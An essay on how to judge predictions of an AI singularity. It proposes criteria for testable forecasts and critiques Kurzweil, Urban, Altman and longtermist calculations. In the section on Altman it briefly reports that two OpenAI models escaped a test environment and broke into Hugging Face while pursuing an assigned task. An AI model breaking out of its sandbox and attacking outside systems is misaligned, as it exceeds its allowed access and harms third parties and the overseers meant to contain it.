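People often describe the future for reasons other than predicting it accurately. Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, writes that it has served as "a projection screen for our hopes and fears", as a setting for drama and satire, and as a banner for political movements. He does not object to these uses. The problem is that readers can mistake a story for a forecast. A film may show machines taking over in a single night because a forty-year takeover would be dull to watch, so the speed is not evidence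 of how quickly real machines could take over.

Bostrom wanted realistic forecasts because governments already rely on assumptions about the distant future, often unexamined, when they store nuclear waste or fund research. Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, had argued that preparing for the future requires knowledge, a capacity to learn, attention to the present and healthy institutions, but not accurate prediction. Bostrom replied that all four depend on prediction. Experience, for example, is useful only if the lessons of the past will still apply.

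He also treated predictability as a matter of degree. People may not know where a traveller is an hour after she sets out, but they may be fairly sure that she will have arrived after five hours. Ruling out a single scenario gives some knowledge of the future, as does showing that one set of probabilities is less reasonable than another. Futurists therefore can't excuse a vague forecast by saying that the singularity is beyond all prediction. In *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) had already proposed a new type of philosophy "whose aim is prediction".

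### Seven criteria

A careful forecaster of the singularity does seven things:

- Names a quantity that people can measure, and says how to measure it. "Progress" and "intelligence" don't qualify without a unit.
- Describes a mechanism, so that others can check each step. A trend line on its own gives no warning of when the trend will end.
- Gives a probability. "Will" can mean anything from 60% to 99%.
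- Covers a range of outcomes. Someone who offers only paradise or extinction has left out every world in which AI makes people richer and their lives somewhat more dangerous.
- States in advance what would show the forecast to be wrong, as Vinge did when he described a world in which hardware progress levelled off.
- Keeps the forecast apart from hope and fear. Whether something will happen and whether it would be good are different questions.
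- Discloses any interest in being believed. A forecaster with money at stake may be right, but readers have more reason to look for evidence that he left out.

People can use these criteria to judge whether a claim is testable, but a claim can meet most of them and still fail. Von Foerster and his colleagues named a quantity, explained why it would grow, gave a margin of error and made their forecast conditional on the old pattern continuing, but the population still diverged from their curve.

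### A testable version of "the singularity will come by 2045"

Bostrom points out that people who believe in the singularity usually make two separate claims: that the change will be extremely fast, and that it will come within a few decades. Someone could accept either and reject the other. The sentence "the singularity will come by 2045" combines them and leaves both vague. The table corrects the sentence one part at a time.

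| Original | What is wrong with it | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| "The singularity" | Names no quantity | In one calendar year, the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed standard falls at least 27-fold |
| No mechanism | Companies might speed up progress just by buying more chips | Research staff and computing power no more than triple in that year |
| No break in history | A burst of progress inside AI companies might change little elsewhere | World output grows by at least 30% in a year |
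| "will" | Gives no probability | 25% chance |
| "by 2045" | Could mean the start or the end of the year | By 31 December 2045 |
| No other outcomes | Hides what the forecaster expects otherwise | A probability for each alternative |
| No way to be wrong before 2045 | Nobody can learn from it for almost two decades | A checkpoint in 2032 |

The computation needed to reach a given standard has recently fallen about threefold a year, so a 27-fold fall would be three years of progress in one. The figure of 30% is the usual threshold for explosive economic growth. The full claim now reads:

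> There is a 25% chance that both of these events will happen by 31 December 2045. First, the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed standard falls at least 27-fold in one calendar year, while research staff and computing power at AI companies no more than triple. Second, world output grows by at least 30% in that year or a later one. There is a 30% chance that only the first will happen, a 5% chance that only the second will, and a 40% chance that neither will. If AI systems do most of the research at leading companies by 2032 and the computation needed still falls only threefold a year, the 25% estimate should drop below 10%.

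The percentages only illustrate the form, and a forecaster would have to defend them. The forecast also leaves out how anyone should feel about the result. The forecaster would also disclose personal interests, such as shares in an AI company.

The new version should mention the arrival of minds that people cannot understand only if someone can name something observable that such minds would cause. A believer might complain that this omits the main point, but if the believer can't name such an effect, the original sentence contained no prediction about those minds either.

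A single outcome can show which of two forecasters did better, even though it can't refute a forecast of 25%. One common method squares the gap between the probability and the result, so lower scores are better. If neither event happens, someone who gave the combination a 25% chance scores 0.06 and someone who gave it 80% scores 0.64. If both happen, their scores are 0.56 and 0.04. Scores over many such questions, including the checkpoints along the way, show whose judgement to trust.

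### Kurzweil's books

Kurzweil meets more of these criteria than his harshest critics suggest. He names a quantity (computing power per dollar), proposes a mechanism and gives dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes his prediction that by 2029 an AI will "do everything that any human being can do". Anyone could refute this at the end of 2029 by finding one ordinary task that no machine can do.

His 2045 forecast is different because it switches from computing to "effective intelligence," which he expects people to multiply a billionfold by merging with machines. Computing has a price and a unit, but nobody can say what a billion times a person's effective intelligence would be, so nobody could tell whether the increase was only a millionfold. He gives no probability for this outcome and describes no serious alternative.

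Bostrom suggests economic growth as a fairer index of progress than the technologies Kurzweil chose, because it includes every innovation and weights each by its economic importance. The world economy has doubled roughly every 20 years. At that rate, it would be only about four times as large in 2045 as it was when Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near*. Bostrom adds that the historian Vaclav Smil considered the 1880s the most innovative decade in history, which would be odd if progress had been accelerating since then. But Smil's choice depends on which inventions he counts as important, so it has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart of major events.

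Kurzweil's hopes are evident in his forecasts. The science journalist Horgan (2025) notes in *The Singularity Cult* that Kurzweil, at 77, still insisted that science was about to conquer death. This is a reason to check his dates for medical advances with special care, but not to doubt his data on computer prices, which other people can look up.

### Tim Urban's staircase

Many readers first met the subject in *The Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (Urban, 2015), a two-part essay on the blog Wait But Why. The second part clearly explains how a machine that thinks faster differs from one that thinks better. Urban writes that a chimpanzee whose brain was sped up thousands of times still could not learn in ten years to assemble a complicated model with tools, which a person could do in a few hours.

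He then pictures intelligence as a staircase. A machine two steps above us would surpass us by as much as we surpass chimpanzees. A self-improving machine might take years to climb one step from the chimpanzee's level, but only hours to climb one when it is two steps above us. At ten steps above us, it might climb four steps every second.

Urban doesn't give an equation, but these figures imply one. If "hours" means three hours, the machine becomes about 43,000 times faster over eight steps, so each step takes a little over a quarter as long as the one before. If that continued, the machine would climb infinitely many steps in about four hours. The passage therefore describes a mathematical singularity. The shrinking times guarantee that result, and the only support for them is the idea that a smarter machine improves itself faster.

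Six years earlier, Bostrom had pointed out that this may not be enough if each improvement is harder to find than the last. The staircase doesn't show this difficulty, and its steps have no unit, so nobody can say how much harder the third step above us is than the second.

Urban hedges honestly, writing "might" and "perhaps" and calling the scenario "distinctly possible", but a reader could take those words to mean 2% or 50%. His subtitle offers two outcomes, immortality and extinction, which probably helped make the essay so popular. He also concludes from a comparison with chimpanzees that we could never understand what a machine two steps above us in intelligence does, even if it tried to explain. That is less certain than it sounds, because people can often check a proof they could never have found, whereas chimpanzees can't follow any explanation in words.

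### What Sam Altman said

On a podcast released on 25 July 2026, Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) made this sound like an announcement, and the article explained that AI had reached a threshold at which it can improve itself. The remarks it quoted mentioned neither a threshold nor self-improvement. In them, Altman said he and his colleagues were living through the moment they used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way".

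He immediately added that he had waited for this all his life and that it would be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". He was combining a forecast with a hope, as the head of a company that sells AI and needs investors. He also called other companies' visions of the future "quite terrifying" and promised to push against them. ABC News noted that the stock market and the wider economy have come to rely on huge spending on AI, so many people have a financial stake in whether they believe him.

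More seriously, nothing could show Altman's remark to be wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, contrasts Altman's gradual transformation, which begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal, with the unmistakable break Kurzweil describes. On Altman's account, every new AI capability counts as another sign that the singularity has come, and life going on as usual is consistent with it too.

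Several critics answered him with their own conditions for a singularity. Brian Jackson of the Info-Tech Research Group told Quiroz-Gutierrez that it would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. A few days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Those models were trying to complete a task that people had given them, and OpenAI could still shut them down.

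Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, say that a singularity requires AI to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence. They argue that today's systems do neither, since a model's internal settings stay fixed while people use it, and the model that attacked Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. But the feedback loop that economists study requires only that one model help build the next, even if no model rewrites itself while running. They also say that humans and machines share no single scale of intelligence, and if that is true, no evidence could show that AI had met their second condition.

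In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rightly complained that none of the chief executives making claims about the singularity "has actually defined what they mean". But his own forecast, that no singularity will happen this decade, needs a definition just as much. He did suggest what to look for when he pointed out that people can still switch these systems off and that no age of abundance has begun.

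On another podcast, on 6 December, Altman agreed with what he called "the SF crowd" that the world is "on the eve of the singularity" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*). In July he had said it was already under way, so if he meant the same event both times, one of the statements is false. More likely he uses the word loosely for a time of very rapid change, and neither remark was a forecast in the sense that matters here.

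Altman was more careful in other parts of the December interview. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he had "not super-high" confidence that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that he wanted limits on "how fast and how far that is allowed to go". He named a mechanism, admitted doubt and reached a conclusion that he said he regretted as a "natural-born tech accelerationist". His statement of confidence was still vague, since "not super-high" could mean 40% or 90%.

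He was vaguer about what would come next. He thought new models might make space elevators or nanobots possible, that the common cold would disappear, and that GDP might fall even as life improved greatly. But if GDP can fall during a boom, we can't use it to tell whether the boom has happened, and he proposed no other measure.

In a Chinese translation of the interview, 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), Altman says that in 2000 people could predict 2020 quite well, that in 2020 they could still roughly predict 2025, and that he can no longer say anything confident about 2029. Researchers could test this by comparing the accuracy of forecasts made in different years and over different time spans. The poor results of the 2022 tournament support his claim for AI. But he overstates how well people in 2000 could predict 2020, since hardly anyone then foresaw the financial crisis of 2008 or the pandemic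 of 2020.

Altman can make testable forecasts. In a June 2025 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), he wrote that 2026 would probably bring AI systems "that can figure out novel insights". That forecast came true. The day before the December podcast, for instance, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had found new mathematical weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet. His forecast for 2027, robots that can do tasks in the real world, is much weaker because factory robots have done that for decades.

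### A formal model for comparison

Cunningham and colleagues modelled AI research and estimated a loop strength of 0.6. They named what they were measuring and stated the value above which progress would sustain its own acceleration. They also listed the data that would change their estimate, so an AI company could prove them wrong now by publishing its records. The table contrasts their work with the three popular accounts.

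| Criterion | Kurzweil's books | Urban's staircase | Altman in December 2026 | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Computing per dollar, then "effective intelligence" | Steps with no unit | None | Efficiency of AI algorithms |
| Mechanism | Technology helps people build better technology | Smarter machines improve themselves faster | AI improves AI | AI improves AI, in three separate links |
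| Probability | None | "Distinctly possible" | "Not super-high" confidence of safety | None for the whole event |
| Range of outcomes | Mainly one | Two extremes | Good and bad, without detail | Fading, sustained or uneven acceleration |
| How it could be wrong | Dated milestones, often loosely worded | Not stated | Not stated | Loop strength stays below 1 |
| Hope and fear kept apart | No | No | No | Yes |

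The formal model is better, but it gives no date, no probability that the loop will pass the threshold and no account of how people would live afterwards. Those are the things most people want to know, and those who look for answers will get them from Urban and Altman.

### Where both traditions came from

The researchers and the enthusiasts share a history. In the 1980s the writer Max More founded Extropianism, a libertarian form of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and death. Its followers discussed AI, life extension and space settlement on a mailing list that Bostrom posted to as a graduate student. According to Gleiberman (2023), in *Effective Altruism*, Bostrom and others later set up more respectable organisations, including the World Transhumanist Association and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, so that academics and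 policymakers would take transhumanism seriously.

Yudkowsky's group, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, began as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In 2002 it asked donors on its website, "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" and promised that smarter-than-human AI would directly solve problems such as cancer, AIDS and world hunger. Gleiberman quotes this appeal as an early version of the arguments effective altruists now use. The appeal fails nearly all of the seven criteria, and the people who made it had an obvious interest in being believed.

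Gleiberman calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Her best evidence is a 2002 strategy document in which the transhumanist James Hughes advised fellow transhumanists to stress safety and fair access because this would win more public support. She adds that insiders replaced "singularity" with "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" to avoid the older term's fringe associations.

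The document shows that some leaders thought hard about presentation, but it is weak evidence that they invented the worry about safety for that purpose. Good wrote in 1959 about the extermination of the human race, long before there was a movement to protect. People also had a better reason than presentation to change their vocabulary. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, the novelist Ramez Naam complains that "singularity" implies a jump to infinity that nobody expects, and that it encourages "sloppy and even magical reasoning". George Dvorsky, who firmly believes in machine superintelligence, agrees that it is time to retire the term.

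The circles that promoted the singularity also produced some of the best criticism of that promotion. Yudkowsky's institute published his careful separation of three ideas that people had confused for years. Stuart Armstrong, who had outsiders score Kurzweil's predictions, worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. Hal Finney, an Extropian, raised the objection about diminishing returns that economists later built into their models.

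### Religion and TESCREAL

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres group these movements under the label "TESCREAL". It stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (a belief in humanity's destiny in space), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper they argued that these ideologies descend from twentieth-century eugenics and drive the race to build general AI. They also argued that engineers can't properly test the safety of a system meant to do everything, because a test needs a defined purpose.

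In *Insidious Imaginaries*, a critical survey, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) develops this case. He cites a racist email that Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list in 1996, and considers Bostrom's 2023 apology inadequate. He adds that existential risk researchers are mostly white men from wealthy countries, whose idea of a desirable future may not be everyone's. He also notes that leading AI companies warn of disaster and then suggest that only companies with strong internal safeguards should be allowed to build the most powerful systems, which would keep out competitors.

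That last suspicion also applies to Altman's call for shared limits. But a warning can be true even if it benefits the person giving it. A large airline might welcome strict safety rules because small rivals can't afford them, and the rules might still prevent crashes.

Comparisons between the singularity and religion are older than the TESCREAL label. Horgan calls the singularity a cult for people who think they are too clever to worship God. Believers expect to live to see a transformation that will end death, and they say it will solve whatever problem anyone raises. Grba reports a way to test individual sentences of this kind by replacing "superintelligence" or "singularity" with "magic" or "deity" and seeing whether the meaning changes. It hardly changes in "don't worry about climate change, the singularity will fix it". The test does not count against measurable claims such as "doubling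 the number of AI researchers doubles the efficiency of algorithms", which contains neither term.

Bostrom describes one route to superintelligence in detail, so Grba goes too far when he says that Bostrom never explains how it would emerge. People would scan a brain, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the result on a computer. Anyone with enough hardware could then copy this mind in minutes or hours, so the supply of skilled workers could explode without any single mind becoming smarter. Nobody can do this yet, and perhaps nobody ever will. But critics can examine each step, which they could not do if Bostrom had left the process unexplained.

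An idea's origin does not determine whether it is true. Kepler cast horoscopes, but his laws of planetary motion are still correct. Many people with no tie to transhumanism now study the same questions, including economists who specialise in growth, and some of the strongest arguments against an intelligence explosion come from Thorstad, a philosopher who takes longtermists' reasoning seriously enough to check their calculations. The history can still show where to look for gaps, because a small group of similar people may never think to ask some questions and may prefer some answers if it depends on donors.

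Dvorsky wrote partly to rebut an article in *Popular Science* that called the singularity a faith-based idea. He insisted that technology could escape our understanding and control. But he also said that it doesn't matter whether this takes decades or centuries and that discussing dates is unproductive. Without a date, his prediction can never be proved wrong, which is what the critics mean by faith.

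### How numbers can mislead

Formal work can also make guesses look more rigorous than they are. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) call longtermist calculations "a mere pretense of theoretical rigor" in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. We can estimate a coin's chance of landing heads from repeated trials, but estimates of the chance of human-level AI by 2030 come from asking people what they think. Multiplying those estimates by trillions of future lives adds no evidence for them.

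Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that their figure of a trillion lives saved for $100 has this weakness. Errors in the inputs also multiply. If a calculation multiplies five inputs, and each could be three times too high or too low, the answer could be 243 times too high or too low. A result of 1,000 lives might then mean about 4 or 243,000.

Numbers can also hide choices about what to include. Loi and colleagues describe a route to disaster that longtermists seldom model: violations of human rights weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and the world can't deal with the next great threat. Such a chain is hard to model, so researchers may underrate it. These calculations can't include duties that people must not trade for benefits elsewhere, such as respect for basic rights. Loi and colleagues add that AI companies have little to fear from a focus on extinction, because it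 doesn't threaten their present income.

These are good criticisms of particular calculations, but they don't justify giving up on probabilities. A government deciding whether to prepare for something unprecedented has to judge how likely it is, and writing that judgement down lets others dispute it. When Loi and colleagues call their own route to collapse "comparably plausible", they make the same sort of judgement without a number. They don't reject the underlying concern, since they accept that future people matter and are willing to borrow quantitative methods.

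They also object that forecasters treat superintelligence as inevitable, and so as a fixed condition of every policy rather than something policy can change. Forecasters can meet this objection by making their claims conditional. Voters can see that they have a choice if the forecast is "a 25% chance if spending keeps growing as it does now, and 5% if governments limit the largest training runs."

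Even an honest average of expert opinion can mislead. In 2009, Bostrom listed the few serious estimates of human survival he knew of. The philosopher John Leslie put the risk of extinction within five centuries at 30%, and the astronomer Martin Rees thought humanity had no better than an even chance of surviving this century. Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the risk of existential disaster below 25%. But he warned that people who consider the danger severe are more likely to write books about it. Averaging such estimates would not remove this bias, and reporting the result to a decimal place would make it look scientific.

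The main assumption of a formal model can also be in a place where few readers will look. One of the models behind *AI 2027*, for example, is based on the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. Urban's staircase rests on the same kind of assumption, but it is much easier to spot.

### What popular work does well

Many people who will never read an economics paper will vote on how governments treat AI. A good popular essay gives them the concepts they need, such as the difference between a faster mind and a better one. Stories also raise questions that models leave out. To show what their growth rates for AI research would mean, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagined President Kennedy with 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum.

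Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely to come true, even though vivid detail makes it feel more likely. If a story depends on ten events and each has a 90% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has only about a 35% chance of coming true. Writers can avoid misleading readers by saying which parts are predictions and which are invented. Horgan, who has mocked the singularity since 2008, does not object to the physicists Freeman Dyson and David Deutsch. Their visions of the future are at least as grand as Kurzweil's, but they only ask readers to imagine them.
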